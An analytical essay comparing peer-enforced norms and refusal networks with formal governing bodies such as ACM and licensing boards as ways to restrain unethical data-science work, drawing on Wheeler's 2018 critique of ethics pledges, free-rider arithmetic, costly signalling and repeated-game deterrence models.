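# Peer-enforced norms and formal governing bodies as ways to manage ethical risk in technical professions

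## What peer enforcement and governing bodies are

Peer enforcement and governing bodies are two ways a technical profession can restrain harmful work by its practitioners. Under peer enforcement, practitioners penalise someone who breaks a shared norm, without an official body deciding the case. A governing body is an organisation with authority to set rules for a profession, judge breaches and penalise them. Medicine has long had such bodies. The Royal College of Physicians' 1518 charter gave it the power to license qualified practitioners and punish malpractice. Most software developers and data scientists have no governing body that could stop them practising.

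### Basic terms

Ethical harms go beyond physical injury. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues) takes its definitions from BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. A toy bear that persuades a child it has feelings for her is an ethical hazard, even if it cannot physically injure her. BSI (2023), the body that publishes the standard, counts physical, psychological and social hazards as ethical hazards. These definitions apply equally well to software, data work and engineering.

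A technical profession is an occupation whose members sell specialised technical skill that clients and the public cannot easily check. *Ethical issues across different fields of forensic science* uses a stricter definition, which distinguishes a profession from a trade by its self-imposed code of conduct. Software development only partly meets this definition. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that several countries do not recognise it as a regulated profession. Rule-makers may therefore have nobody to impose rules on. The broader definition, which includes programmers and data scientists, is more useful for comparing ways to restrain them.

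A norm is a rule of conduct that practitioners expect one another to keep, whether or not it is written down. Practitioners and organisations that keep the norm are called adherents, and those that don't are called non-adherents. Peer enforcement can be as mild as gossip or an unenthusiastic reference. Refusal to work is a stronger form, in which practitioners decline to join, hire, serve or supply a non-adherent. A licence is legal permission to practise, which some governing bodies can grant, limit or withdraw.

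These are only some of the forces that control people's behavior. The Yale law professor Ellickson, in *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, sorts them by who does the controlling: the person's own conscience, the victim who retaliates, or a third party, which may be acquaintances enforcing a norm, a private association, or the state. In Ellickson's example, the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit an Italian defender at the 2014 football World Cup. Brazilian prosecutors brought no case, and Ellickson found no sign two years later that opponents had retaliated on the field. FIFA, the sport's private association, banned Suárez from its matches for four months and from nine games with the national team, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs.

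### Four arrangements under one name

"Self-regulation" commonly refers to four arrangements with very different consequences for violators. An unenforced code is a published set of principles that nobody has the job of enforcing. A refusal network is a group of practitioners who will not work with violators. A voluntary society can expel its members. A statutory board, set up by a legislature, can withdraw a licence.

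| Arrangement | Who makes the rule | Who detects a breach | Who decides | What the violator loses | Reach over outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforced code | A society, company or industry group | Nobody in particular | Each practitioner, about their own conduct | Nothing certain; perhaps some reputation | None |
| Refusal network | Practitioners, by custom or public pledge | Anyone who deals with the violator | Each adherent separately | Colleagues, contracts, suppliers | Outsiders owe it no obedience, but adherents can refuse to deal with them |
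| Voluntary society | The society | Usually whoever files a complaint | A committee or council | Membership and its privileges | Little or none over non-members |
| Statutory board | The legislature, and the board under its authority | Complainants and the board's staff | The board, usually with appeal to a court | The licence, and with it the right to practise | Anyone in the territory who does the work that the law reserves |

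Voluntary societies and statutory boards are both governing bodies, but only the boards are backed by the state. Ellickson notes that a state has a territory and aspires to ultimate control over private violence within it, while an association commonly has no territory and cannot claim such control. A person who leaves a society can keep working, whereas leaving a board's register ends the right to do work reserved for registered practitioners.

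### The credit model: one case under each arrangement

In an invented case, a lender asks a data team to deploy a model that decides which loan applications to approve. The team tests the model on past borrowers who repaid in full and finds that it would have rejected 10 percent of those from the majority population and 25 percent of those from one minority. The team calls this unfair. The lender answers that a given score predicts default equally well in both groups, and wants the model in service within a month. If the team refuses, a second team is ready to take the contract. Lending law may forbid such a model in some countries, but the case concerns what the profession itself can do.

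Katyal observes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that an algorithm's mistake can be ruinous for poorer people, who may lose access to credit, housing or work. The relevant norm is that practitioners do not deploy a credit model that their own tests show to be unfair.

Under an unenforced code, the first team can cite a written standard. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international membership society for computing, publishes a closely relevant one. Its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (ACM, 2018) asks professionals to evaluate systems thoroughly, with extraordinary care over machine learning, to report signs of risk that might result in harm, and to avoid creating technologies that disenfranchise people. It leaves the final decision on whether to take an assignment to the professional's own ethical judgment. Without ACM's disciplinary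 process, compliance would depend entirely on that judgment. The code may still matter, because Data & Society's *Ethics Codes*, a history of such documents, lists support for individuals under pressure among their purposes, and a team that can cite its profession's principles has a stronger case than one with only its own scruples. But the second team can read the same code and deploy the model without penalty. Practitioners often do not follow the existing computing and engineering codes, according to *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, which suggests competitive pressure and limited education among the reasons.

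In a refusal network, the first team declines the work and tells others why. Other adherents then turn the lender down. If the second team deploys the model anyway, adherents stop subcontracting to that team, and good candidates stop applying for its jobs. Wheeler proposes a network of this kind, in which practitioners would refuse to work with those who do not comply. The lender belongs to no profession and has signed nothing, but the refusals still affect it because it needs people to build and maintain the model.

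Peer enforcement works only if adherents hear of the breach and agree that it was one. The lender has a respectable argument about what fairness means, and if half the network accepts it, that half will keep working with the second team. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast identify two problems that any system of decentralised punishment has to solve. People who punish by withdrawing cooperation need a shared scheme for classifying conduct as punishable or not, and they need a reason to punish even when doing so harms their own interests. An institution can supply the scheme and leave the punishing to ordinary people. In the credit case, a respected group of statisticians with no power over anyone might publish a test for unfair lending models, which would let scattered teams refuse the same contracts.

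Refusal can also depend on law to varying degrees. In *Norms and Law*, Richman distinguishes informal pressure that works because credible legal rights back it from shunning that keeps order without them. A team that withdraws under an ethics clause in its contract relies partly on the courts, while colleagues who quietly stop returning another team's calls rely on shunning alone.

A voluntary society has a written procedure. Under the process ACM used in 2022, a colleague who learned what the second team had done could file a complaint against the team's leader, if the leader was a member, ordinarily within 180 days. The chair of the ethics committee would screen the complaint and could order an inquiry, which ACM aimed to finish in six months. If the leader contested the outcome before ACM's council, three-quarters of all council members had to vote for any penalty. Penalties ranged from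 a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and the model would keep scoring applicants while the case was pending. ACM could also decline the case if another institution had a more substantial interest in it, as a financial regulator might well have.

The effect of expulsion depends on how much membership matters to the person expelled. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, the council revoked the membership of a computer engineering professor in 2021 because he had subverted peer review at several conferences, and ACM barred him from publishing in its proceedings and journals until 2036. The publication ban is a heavy loss for an academic in that field, but a data scientist who builds credit models and publishes nothing would hardly notice it. In American petroleum geology, by contrast, Data & Society reports that practitioners almost have to belong to the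 professional society to take part in the industry. Expulsion from such a society is close to losing a licence, although no statute gives it that effect.

Formal penalties can also lead to informal ones. In Communications of the ACM in about 2023, ACM's committee on disclosure acknowledged that some communities had isolated or shunned offenders well beyond anything ACM had imposed. The committee was considering how much to reveal about its cases, and its lawyers warned that revealing more would carry a significant risk of defamation claims. Such secrecy leaves people who might refuse to work with an offender without the facts they would act on.

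A code can move from one arrangement to another. According to Data & Society, ACM's 1992 revision moved from a punitive model, which had created too many judicial problems, towards an educational one. By 2018 the code again referred members to an enforcement policy. The list of principles alone does not show which arrangement is in force.

Suppose a legislature required a licence for anyone who puts a credit model into service, and a statutory board oversaw the licences. After a complaint and a hearing, the board could suspend the second team's leader, who would then break the law by continuing. The lender holds no licence and is outside the board's authority, but it could no longer lawfully replace a scrupulous team with an unlicensed one. The board would also have to settle the argument about fairness, and its answer, good or bad, would bind every licensed practitioner.

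The statute sets the limits of that reach. In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) describes broad exemptions, limited enforcement and little interest elsewhere; ACM itself opposed licensing as premature. If the imagined credit-model law exempted a company's own employees, the lender could hire the second team as staff and carry on.

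### Free riders and second-order free riders

The second team shows why restraint is hard to sustain. It is a free rider, meaning someone who benefits from others' restraint or effort without contributing. Lenders buy credit models, and the public tolerates them, partly because most teams do not ship models they know to be unfair. The second team shares the benefit of that trust and also takes the contract that the first team turned down.

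Suppose ten teams serve the market and each is offered one such contract. Accepting it brings a profit of 10, but every unfair model in service damages trust and costs each of the ten teams 3. These figures leave out the harm to rejected applicants. If *k* other teams have accepted, a team that refuses ends with −3*k* and a team that accepts ends with 10 − 3(*k* + 1), so accepting is better by 7 whatever the others do. But if all ten accept, each gains 10 and loses 30, which leaves every team 20 worse off than if all had refused.

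*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) considers the same problem for the individual developer, whom an employer can replace for refusing unethical work. The paper argues that if employers knew all developers followed the same code of ethics, they would be unlikely to replace someone who refused, so developers could refuse safely. It proposes a unified profession, with national organisations that keep registers of developers as medical societies do for doctors.

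Peer enforcement offers another way out by making the contract unprofitable to accept. If each team that refuses to deal with the violator costs it 1 in lost business, refusal by all nine costs it 9, more than the 7 it stood to gain. But refusing also costs each adherent, say, 2 in forgone subcontracts. A second-order free rider keeps the norm but leaves the cost of punishing violators to others. Here, that is a team that would never deploy the unfair model itself but keeps trading with the team that did. If one of the nine does this, the violator still loses 8, which is enough to deter it, so each team has reason to hope to be that one. If three do it, the violator loses only 6, and breaking the norm is profitable again. This is the second of Hadfield and Weingast's two problems, giving punishers a reason to punish.

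A governing body eases the difficulty by paying for investigation and judgment out of dues, fees or taxes, but somebody usually still has to come forward. In the credit case, the likely witness is a junior analyst on the second team, who would risk a job to file a complaint that would mostly benefit strangers. ACM's disclosure committee put complaints under the code at five to ten a year, of which two to five fell within its scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. Those numbers are equally consistent with a profession that has few breaches and one whose members see breaches but leave the complaint to someone else.

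## The argument for refusing to work with those who do not comply

When data scientists tried to write a code of ethics in 2017 and 2018, Schaun Wheeler, an anthropologist and data scientist, responded by arguing for peer enforcement. Wheeler held that a code anyone could sign without giving anything up would do more harm than good, and wanted trust to depend on actions that require personal sacrifice, as judged by people who have worked with the practitioner. Where a profession has no licence to withdraw, the natural sanction in such a system is to refuse to work with those who fall short.

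### The 2018 code and its critic

The project began on 24 September 2017 at the Data for Good Exchange, a conference at the New York headquarters of the financial data company Bloomberg. Bloomberg, the data company BrightHive and the community Data for Democracy announced that they would draft ethical principles for data scientists. According to Bloomberg's *Data scientists to develop their own version of the 'Hippocratic Oath'* (2017), more than 2,000 data scientists had already joined the discussion, and Natalie Evans Harris of BrightHive compared the planned code to the physicians' oath. In its *Code of Ethics*, Data for Democracy promised a community-driven document to guide a data scientist in being "a thoughtful, responsible agent of change".

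DJ Patil, who had been US chief data scientist under President Obama, called for such a code early in 2018. In the passage that Global Nerdy's *Data science reading list for Wednesday, October 31, 2018* (2018) reprints, Patil wanted principles by which data scientists could "guide and hold each other accountable". On 6 February the Exchange met again, in San Francisco. Green (2018), in *Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing*, recalls dozens of people in the room and hundreds more on the livestream, commenting on a first draft that Green had helped to write. The day produced 20 principles, among them "Bias will exist. Measure it. Plan for it." The organisers hoped that 100,000 people would sign the final version, according to WIRED's *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?*

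Wheeler, then at the marketing company Valassis, followed the meeting online and told WIRED that the draft looked like a list of principles no one would disagree with. He had already published one sceptical post on HackerNoon, a technology site, on 2 February. A second, *An ethical code can't be about ethics*, appeared on the day of the meeting. The fullest statement of his alternative came on 28 February from Wheeler (2018), in *Can we be honest about ethics?*

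In that last post, Wheeler attacks the Manifesto for Data Practices, which he took to be the Exchange's work. LF AI & Data (2020) traces it instead to the company data.world and a leadership summit in 2017. A footnote in a National Academies report gives the manifesto's web address for the Exchange's principles, which may explain the confusion. The manifesto had more than 1,000 signatories when data.world (2018) formally launched it on 6 March. The mistake does little to weaken Wheeler's argument, because supporters could sign either document without giving anything up.

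### From free signatures to refusal

The argument for refusal runs in five steps:

1. Signing a code costs nothing, so good and bad practitioners both sign, and the signature hides the bad ones.
2. Most harm from data work comes from incompetence, not malice, so better principles would not have prevented it.
3. An enforced rule acts as a fence. People feel safe anywhere inside it, and risky practice builds up just short of the line.
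4. Trust should therefore rest on peers' judgement of conduct that costs the practitioner something, such as teaching others or admitting ignorance.
5. Practitioners should refuse to work with those who fall short.

Wheeler's posts of 2 and 28 February, which contain the points about signatures, incompetence and costly conduct, come close to advocating refusal without spelling it out. In the 2 February post, Wheeler writes that breaking a profession's code should damage a person's reputation and impede their ability to practise, and his specimen oath ends with the violator losing "the trust of those who would seek my help". In the 28 February post, he expects costly requirements to "weed out the less competent and the less ethical", but does not say who would exclude them. In Global Nerdy's extract from the 6 February post, he writes that a code can be meaningful only if everyone adopts it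 freely, in which case it is unnecessary, or if it is a means of coercing and censuring those who disagree. Since Wheeler doubts that data science will get an effective regulator, the coercion has to come from colleagues, clients and employers.

The point about fences goes further than those two posts. In them, Wheeler says only that neither principles nor strong laws and regulators can guarantee ethical results, and that a code longer than a page has become a policy manual.

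Wheeler also writes that costless virtue signalling "creates systemic risk", meaning that it causes a loss of information. Once everyone has signed, anyone hiring a data scientist chooses less well, even if no failure spreads from one project to the next. Systemic risk usually means risk that arises from how the parts of a system are connected or behave alike. If forty lenders bought the same flawed credit model, for example, all forty would turn down the same applicants. *Oaths and the ethics of automated data* (2023) uses "systemic" in a third sense when it criticises the proposed data oath as an individual solution to systemic problems, meaning problems built into institutions and the incentives they create.

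These meanings call for different remedies. Refusing to work with weak practitioners could improve hiring, but it would not change lenders' incentives or stop forty of them from buying from the same competent, well-liked supplier. Peers who recommend the same few people might make that concentration worse. So accepting that ethical problems are systemic risks gives no particular reason to prefer refusal over a regulator.

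### What a free signature changes

Suppose 100 data scientists are looking for work and 70 of them are competent. A lender that picks one at random has a 70 percent chance of choosing a competent one. If it first telephones former colleagues, and the calls expose 20 of the 30 weak candidates, the chance rises to 70 in 80, or 87.5 percent. Now suppose all 100 sign a pledge. Because everyone has signed, the signatures don't help the lender tell the candidates apart. Its chance stays at 87.5 percent if it still makes the calls, but falls back to 70 percent if it accepts a signature instead.

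The harm Wheeler fears therefore depends on employers accepting signatures in place of better checks, and his post gives no example of one who did. Few people seem to have seen much to gain from signing. ADTmag's *Open Source Project Fosters Data Teamwork Best Practices* (2019) reported 1,728 signatories to the manifesto a year after its launch, in a field where the Exchange's organisers had hoped to survey more than 100,000 people. Signing was free, so far more of them should have signed if the reward was worthwhile.

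Companies may be a bigger worry than individuals. The privacy activist Aral Balkan told WIRED that corporations would use the code to look virtuous while carrying on as before. The University of Oxford's *Downsides of codes of ethics* gives the example of Enron, an American company that had an inspiring code of ethics and collapsed because of massive mismanagement.

Leading supporters of the code soon shared part of Wheeler's doubt. Later in 2018 Patil published a short book on data ethics with Hilary Mason and Mike Loukides. Its second chapter, *Of Oaths and Checklists* (O'Reilly), argues that people take an oath once, if at all, and that an oath's principles are too general to guide anyone. It recommends checklists instead.

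Still, a code can be useful without distinguishing good practitioners from bad ones. *Ethics + Data Science* (Patil, 2018) describes technologists with the right instincts who are pushed aside by business pressure, and others who "don't even know what questions to ask". A written standard could help both groups. Gotterbarn and Kreps argue that data professionals who resist harmful work lack "coherence and professional muscle", which a dedicated code might give them. Many people would refuse an unfair project if they expected their colleagues to refuse too, and a common text can create that expectation. These people fall between Wheeler's two cases, because they have not all adopted the norm regardless of what others do, but nobody has to coerce them.

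Wheeler could answer that expectations wear away once the first free rider benefits, but that is a reason to attach a penalty to the pledge. A pledge with a penalty puts signatories at risk even though signing requires no immediate sacrifice, because anyone who later breaks the public promise gives colleagues a clear reason to refuse to work with them. Code for America's *Formalizing an Ethical Data Culture* calls for this kind of arrangement. It proposes a Hippocratic oath "with teeth", a phrase borrowed from the writer Cathy O'Neil, and ties the oath to a data scientist's professional reputation.

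### When a costly act separates good from bad

A costly signal is an act that shows a hidden quality because people who lack the quality would find it too expensive. Let *R* be the reward for being thought competent, for instance the profit on extra contracts. Let *c* be what the act costs a competent person and *d* what it costs a less competent one. The act separates the two groups when

*c* < *R* < *d*.

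The competent then gain by performing the act, and the others would lose. If both costs are below *R*, everyone performs the act, so it doesn't show who is competent. If both are above *R*, nobody performs it.

Teaching is one of Wheeler's two proposals. Suppose the burden of teaching for an hour each month is 1 for a competent data scientist, who loses the time, and 3 for a weak one, who also has to learn the material first and risks revealing their weakness to a student. The reward is 10.

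| Requirement | Cost to the competent | Cost to the less competent | Who complies for a reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Teach 2 hours a month | 2 | 6 | Both |
| Teach 4 hours a month | 4 | 12 | Only the competent |
| Teach 12 hours a month | 12 | 36 | Neither |

Any requirement between 3⅓ and 10 hours works, and the shortest wastes the least time. The requirement must rise with the value of a reputation for competence. If that value rose to 30, the weak practitioner would be willing to teach for four hours, and the profession would have to require more than ten.

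In Wheeler's version of the condition, peers vouch for things that take more from a practitioner than the practitioner gets in return. Taken literally, that is the bottom row of the table, where nobody who weighs the burden against the reward would comply. The idea can still work if competent people enjoy their craft. Someone who gets 5 worth of satisfaction from twelve hours of teaching bears a net burden of 7, which is less than the reward. Wheeler seems to have this in mind when he says that only doctors who knew and cared about their profession would keep making the sacrifice. But the test then measures devotion and spare time along with skill. A competent data scientist with small children may find an hour of teaching as burdensome as a weak data scientist does, and would fail.

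Wheeler does close one loophole by not counting teaching that an employer pays for as part of the job. His historical model is less secure. He describes the original Hippocratic oath as requiring doctors to teach anyone who honestly wished to learn, but the translation in his own first post, on HackerNoon, limits teaching to the doctor's sons, the teacher's sons and students who had sworn the oath, "but to no others". Ancient doctors who kept that clause took on a burden, and they also kept outsiders from learning the trade.

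His second proposal is that practitioners advertise their ignorance. Someone asked to use an unfamiliar algorithm must tell everyone with an immediate stake that they will be learning as they go. This should hurt weak practitioners more, because they have more to admit. If each admission lowers client confidence by 2 points, a competent person who makes two a year loses 4 points, and a weak one who makes seven loses 14. But a practitioner who hides their ignorance looks the same as one who has none to admit. A colleague can confirm that someone taught a course, but usually cannot tell that someone failed to mention never having built a database. People who overrate themselves will not notice that they have something to declare.

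Neither act does much to stop skilled people with bad intentions. A dishonest expert can teach as easily as an honest one. For example, ACM expelled a computer engineering professor for subverting peer review, and teaching is part of a professor's job. Wheeler argues that personal sacrifices deter people who fake competence for side benefits. That may be true, but skilled people with bad intentions don't need to fake competence.

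Wheeler supports his case with the essayist Nassim Taleb's phrase "skin in the game", meaning that people show what they believe by what they stand to lose if they are wrong. This differs from a costly signal, such as hours spent teaching, which are gone whether or not the teacher's credit model later harms anyone. A contractor who must repay the fee if the model proves unfair does have skin in the game. Refusal would add some too, since a practitioner whose work goes badly wrong would lose future colleagues and contracts. So would a custom under which people who vouch for a bad practitioner lose some of their own standing, since they otherwise risk little by giving a reference.

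### Incompetence, haste and orders from above

Wheeler's claim about incompetence rests mainly on three cases. The makers of COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, did not set out to keep poor minorities in prison, "as far as we know". Amazon did not intend to offer same-day delivery only to rich, white postcodes. The designers of a tool for detecting child abuse did not mean to confuse poverty with neglect. Wheeler writes that if any of them had noticed the bias, they would have changed the product before releasing it. *Doing Good Data Science* similarly says that most data scientists and developers want to be fair and do not want to harm the people who use their products.

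Three cases cannot establish what causes most harm, and the claim that the makers would have acted on what they found is a guess about their character. In the credit example, the second team sees the test results and ships the model anyway. Principles might also have helped, since a developer who took "Bias will exist. Measure it." seriously would have had to look for the flaw. Wheeler's best answer is that telling people to measure bias does not teach them how. That is true, but it is a reason to add training to the principle.

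Good and able people also forget things. O'Reilly's *Data's day of reckoning*, which grew out of the same project as Patil's book, points out that principles are easy to forget as a deadline approaches. Its checklist includes whether the team has tested for different error rates among groups of users and whether it can shut the software down if it behaves badly. A competent team can neglect either check simply because nobody asked about it.

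Cases in which someone more powerful wants the bad result are harder for Wheeler. An analyst whose manager orders a faked finding may already be competent, and more skill would only make the fake more convincing. Loukides (2018), in *Don't let your ethical judgement go to sleep*, stresses how much designers, programmers and data scientists depend on their employers. Under Wheeler's own rule, the employer makes the final decision, since a practitioner asked to work in an entirely new area must urge the product's owners to hire someone better qualified but may go ahead if they decline.

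Rishiraj Pravahan, a data scientist at AT&T, told WIRED that he and a colleague turned down a project because they thought another company involved in it was unethical. AT&T respected their wishes, replaced them with other workers and carried on. Writers on data ethics also often use "refusal" to mean refusing a project. Barabas's *Refusal in Data Ethics* describes it as rejecting the default assumptions and problem formulations behind data work. The argument for peer enforcement also asks other practitioners to stop working with whoever took the project on. In Pravahan's case those people were employees of the same company, and he could have lost his job for shunning them.

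Refusal is better aimed at employers than at individual colleagues. If enough good candidates turn down jobs at a company that overrules its own staff, the consequences fall on the company that applied the pressure rather than on the junior analyst who gave in to it. This works best where skilled people are scarce and can easily find other jobs. O'Reilly suggests that companies let any member of a data team halt a product, as workers at Toyota could stop the production line by pulling a cord. But the company has to grant that power, and the companies that most need to may be the least willing.

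If incompetence is the main cause of harm, refusal cannot work mainly by deterrence, because people who fail to foresee a harm will not foresee the penalty for it either. It has to work by selection, keeping the incompetent away from work they cannot do. This could leave beginners with no way to learn, but Wheeler has a good reply in the specimen oath of his first post. Under the oath, practitioners whose skills fall short tell everyone involved that the product will be "the work of a student". Beginners who say so keep the norm, and refusal falls only on people who hide what they cannot do. This is the most attractive form of the argument, because it penalises people for choosing to hide their limits and not for honest inexperience.

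### Rules as fences

The fence argument is aimed at governing bodies. A law might forbid credit models whose rejection rates for two groups differ by more than 10 percentage points. The model in the earlier example would fail because its gap is 15 points. A team could adjust it until the gap is 9.9 points, release it and stop looking for further unfairness. If every team did this, the market would fill with models just under the limit, and a recession that widened each gap by half a point would push them all over it at once. The rule would have removed the worst models but made the remaining ones fail together, which is systemic risk in the strict sense.

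Science has a well-known safeguard of this kind in the *p*-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Many fields treat a value below 0.05 as a finding. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests where no effect exists has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one such value by luck. If the researcher then reports only that test, the threshold makes a false result look reliable.

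Journal editors and reviewers, rather than a licensing board, mostly enforce the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Most of them are researchers themselves, so when they reject other researchers' papers, they are enforcing a peer norm through something close to refusal. People can learn to do just enough to meet any visible, predictable threshold, whoever enforces it. Wheeler's teaching rule would also create such a threshold. It requires practitioners to actually teach most of the time when someone asks for help, so a reluctant one could teach 51 percent of the time and choose the easiest questions.

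The best defence of peer judgement is that colleagues can consider everything they know about a person, including tests left out of a paper, instead of applying a fixed limit. A board can do something similar, though, by enforcing a broad standard such as competent practice. Broad judgement is also harder to predict under either system. If colleagues cannot predict what others will count as a breach, they will not refuse to work with the same people, and Hadfield and Weingast's problem of finding a shared scheme for classifying conduct returns. The fence argument is a reason to be wary of precise rules, but it does not settle whether colleagues or a board should apply the vaguer ones.

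### Whether peers can do the judging

Wheeler's first post contains a strong objection to peer enforcement. He was "pretty sure" that no single data science community was cohesive enough to enforce rules even on its own members. Hippocrates had an easier task, he observed, because his community was his students. Data science also lacked a simple purpose, comparable to saving lives, that members could use to judge doubtful cases. Many practitioners, including Wheeler, were self-taught, so they did not even share a common training. He was objecting to a code of ethics, but a refusal network needs cohesion more than a code does, because people can sign a code without ever meeting or agreeing on a single case.

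His answer is to start small. He writes that if even a small group can agree on what data science is for, it will be in a position to shape the profession. A small network can keep its own projects ethical, but it has much less power over outsiders. In the earlier arithmetic, exclusion by a network of three teams would take away less than half of what the violator gained. Repeated dealings could increase the loss from exclusion, but the violator would still have six other teams to trade with.

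Colleagues also have to be able to see the work, but employers keep much of it confidential. Wheeler admires the physician's duty of secrecy and, in the strong version of that duty, would have professionals treat being asked to sign a non-disclosure agreement as an insult. A data scientist who keeps a former client's secrets, with or without a contract, cannot tell others why they should avoid that client's team. A CV shows which projects someone joined, but seldom how they responded to a bad test result.

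The people a system harms may know more about it than the practitioner's colleagues or clients do. Eubanks (2018), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*, accepts that practitioners should lead the writing of their own code but wants the targets of automated decisions to take part. Families told her repeatedly that digital tools worsened bias and violated their basic rights. Wheeler's surgical comparison allows for such testimony, since Wheeler recommends asking a doctor's patients as well as the doctor's colleagues. When a model is used to decide on loans, however, the lender is the client and the rejected applicant is in the patient's position, and the two may judge the model very differently. A refusal network that consulted only colleagues and clients would miss the applicant's view, but collecting applicants' complaints would require somebody to receive and check them, and the network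 would begin to resemble a governing body.

Peers could most easily act on their ethical judgement when hiring. O'Reilly recommends asking job candidates what they would do if they were told not to use race as an input and then found that other variables stood in for it. A team that rejects a candidate over the answer has refused to work with someone on ethical grounds, and loses almost nothing by doing so. But a candidate can give a good answer without giving anything up, which is the weakness Wheeler found in pledges. The team would learn more by asking a former colleague what the candidate did the last time this happened.

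### The case for a formal body

Wheeler imagines a patient who wants to be sure that a surgeon will not steal a kidney. The patient can rely on a legal system that consistently detects and punishes offences, on the word of people who know the surgeon, or on the surgeon's own promise. Wheeler sets the legal option aside because data science had no such system and might never get one. This argument rests on what was available in 2018, so it does not show that refusal would work better than a board if a legislature were willing to create one.

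Several of Wheeler's own points favour the board. If harm comes mostly from incompetence, the obvious response is to examine people before they practise, which licensing bodies ordinarily do. He compares data science to medicine in the 1900s, but by then the Royal College of Physicians had held licensing powers for nearly four centuries. He also notes in his first post that many medical schools require no oath, which suggests that doctors' conduct depends on something stronger than an oath.

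Unlike scattered colleagues, a board with the right statute behind it can also demand records that an employer would otherwise keep secret, and it can hear the accused before anyone loses a livelihood. A licensing law would have left AT&T with fewer people to replace Pravahan and his colleague. A legislature can also require practitioners to carry insurance. Wheeler dismisses insurance as an expensive and complicated way of dealing with incompetence, but it may compensate the injured person, which refusing to work with the culprit does not do.

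Some who began with voluntary measures came to share this view. The company DrivenData built Deon, a checklist for data scientists, as a grassroots tool for people acting in good faith. Five years later it concluded that practitioners would not lead the way, and it called for watchdogs and enforceable regulation. Balkan wanted people to focus on the European Union's data protection law instead of a pledge. Patil told WIRED that society could not rely on technology companies to consider the effects of their products, and he hoped the draft code would eventually help policymakers set firmer limits.

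The usual objection to official rules is that they arrive late and that the people who write them often do not understand the technology. O'Reilly makes both complaints and cites medical research, where the Obama administration pushed for nearly eight years to update the consent rules used by the institutional review boards that approve experiments on people. A board of practitioners would know the technology better and could revise its standards without waiting for new legislation. It would also be more exposed to capture, meaning that it might serve the people it governs instead of the public, and the record of real boards shows that this danger is serious.

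Despite these objections, refusal has one practical advantage over licensing. A legislature has to decide who counts as a data scientist before it can license the profession, which is difficult because many data scientists are self-taught and they work under many job titles. A few teams that trust one another's judgement can start turning down contracts without settling that question.

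## What models of repeated dealings predict

Refusing to work with violators deters a breach only if the violator loses more from the refusals than they gain from the breach. Economists study this trade-off with repeated games, models in which people face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what others did before. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys the field. In these models, refusal can uphold a norm without an official body if news of breaches travels, replacement partners are hard to find, and witnesses have a reason to report breaches. These conditions are harder to meet in large professions, which strengthens the case for specialists who keep records or impose penalties.

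### The deterrence condition

Suppose a team can make a one-time gain *g* by breaking a norm. Its peers learn of the breach with probability *p*, and if they do, a share *q* of its partners permanently stop dealing with it. Dealing with all its partners is worth *v* to the team per period. The team values a unit of money next period at *δ* units now, where the discount factor *δ* is between 0 and 1. A team that expects to leave the field soon has a low *δ*.

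If every partner refused, the team would lose *v* in every future period. The next period's loss counts as *δv* today, the following one as *δ*²*v*, and so on, and these terms add up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). Only a share *q* of partners refuse, and only if the news gets out, so the expected loss is *p* · *q* times that sum. Breaking the norm is not worthwhile if

*g* ≤ *p* · *q* · *δv*/(1 − *δ*).

When *p* and *q* both equal 1, this is the textbook condition Wolitzky gives for a group that sees every breach and stops cooperating after the first. The condition does not depend on the group's size, so if everyone saw every breach, a profession of 200,000 could enforce a norm as easily as a village could. Size matters because larger groups tend to have lower *p* and *q*.

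Let *g* = 10, *v* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9. Permanent refusal by everyone then costs the team 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18.

| Case | Expected loss | Enough to deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Peers always learn, and all refuse for good | 18 | Yes |
| Peers always learn, and 56 percent refuse for good | 10.1 | Barely |
| Peers learn half the time, and all refuse for good | 9 | No |
| Peers learn 60 percent of the time, and 60 percent refuse for good | 6.5 | No |
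| Peers always learn, and all refuse for good, but start six periods late | 9.6 | No |
| Peers always learn, and all refuse for eight periods | 10.3 | Yes |
| Peers always learn, and all refuse for good, but *δ* is 0.8 | 8 | No |

Secrecy is the hardest of these obstacles to overcome. Employers keep much data work confidential, and if peers learn of only half the breaches, even universal refusal is too weak. Because *p* and *q* are multiplied, a 10 percent rise in the chance of discovery helps as much as a 10 percent rise in the number who refuse. A network that nearly everyone has joined has few members left to add, so it can gain more by learning of more breaches.

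The condition covers only breaches that the violator foresees, so it does not apply to harm from incompetence.

### When the violator can find replacements

If other people will take the adherents' places, the violator loses only the extra amount those people charge. If replacements charge 0.5 more per period, *v* falls from 2 to 0.5, and the violator loses 4.5 instead of 18 when every adherent refuses permanently. To deter a gain of 10, the extra pay would have to reach 1.11 per period, more than half of what all the lost relationships were worth. A slow search for replacements could also deter the violation, but at 0.5 extra per period, the violator would have to go without anyone for five periods before the total loss passed 10.

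Replacements can charge more when they are scarce. If three teams in ten refuse, the other seven still compete for the contract, and the violator pays little extra. If nine refuse, the tenth can charge almost whatever it wants. Most of the added cost to the violator therefore comes from the last teams to join the network. Members are also tempted to leave the network to earn that high price. When AT&T replaced Pravahan and a colleague with other workers, it probably paid almost nothing extra.

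The closest theory concerns people who can leave one partner and start again with another. In Wolitzky's version, new partners know nothing about each other's past. If they all trusted each other from the first day, someone could collect the gain from cheating in every period by leaving and finding a stranger each time. Cooperation therefore survives only if every new partnership begins with a spell of poor terms, which must last eight periods with the figures above. This matches the eight-period refusal in the table, because in both cases the violator spends eight periods without the benefits of cooperation. Honest newcomers also go through this spell, and they lose about 57 percent of what immediate trust would have been worth.

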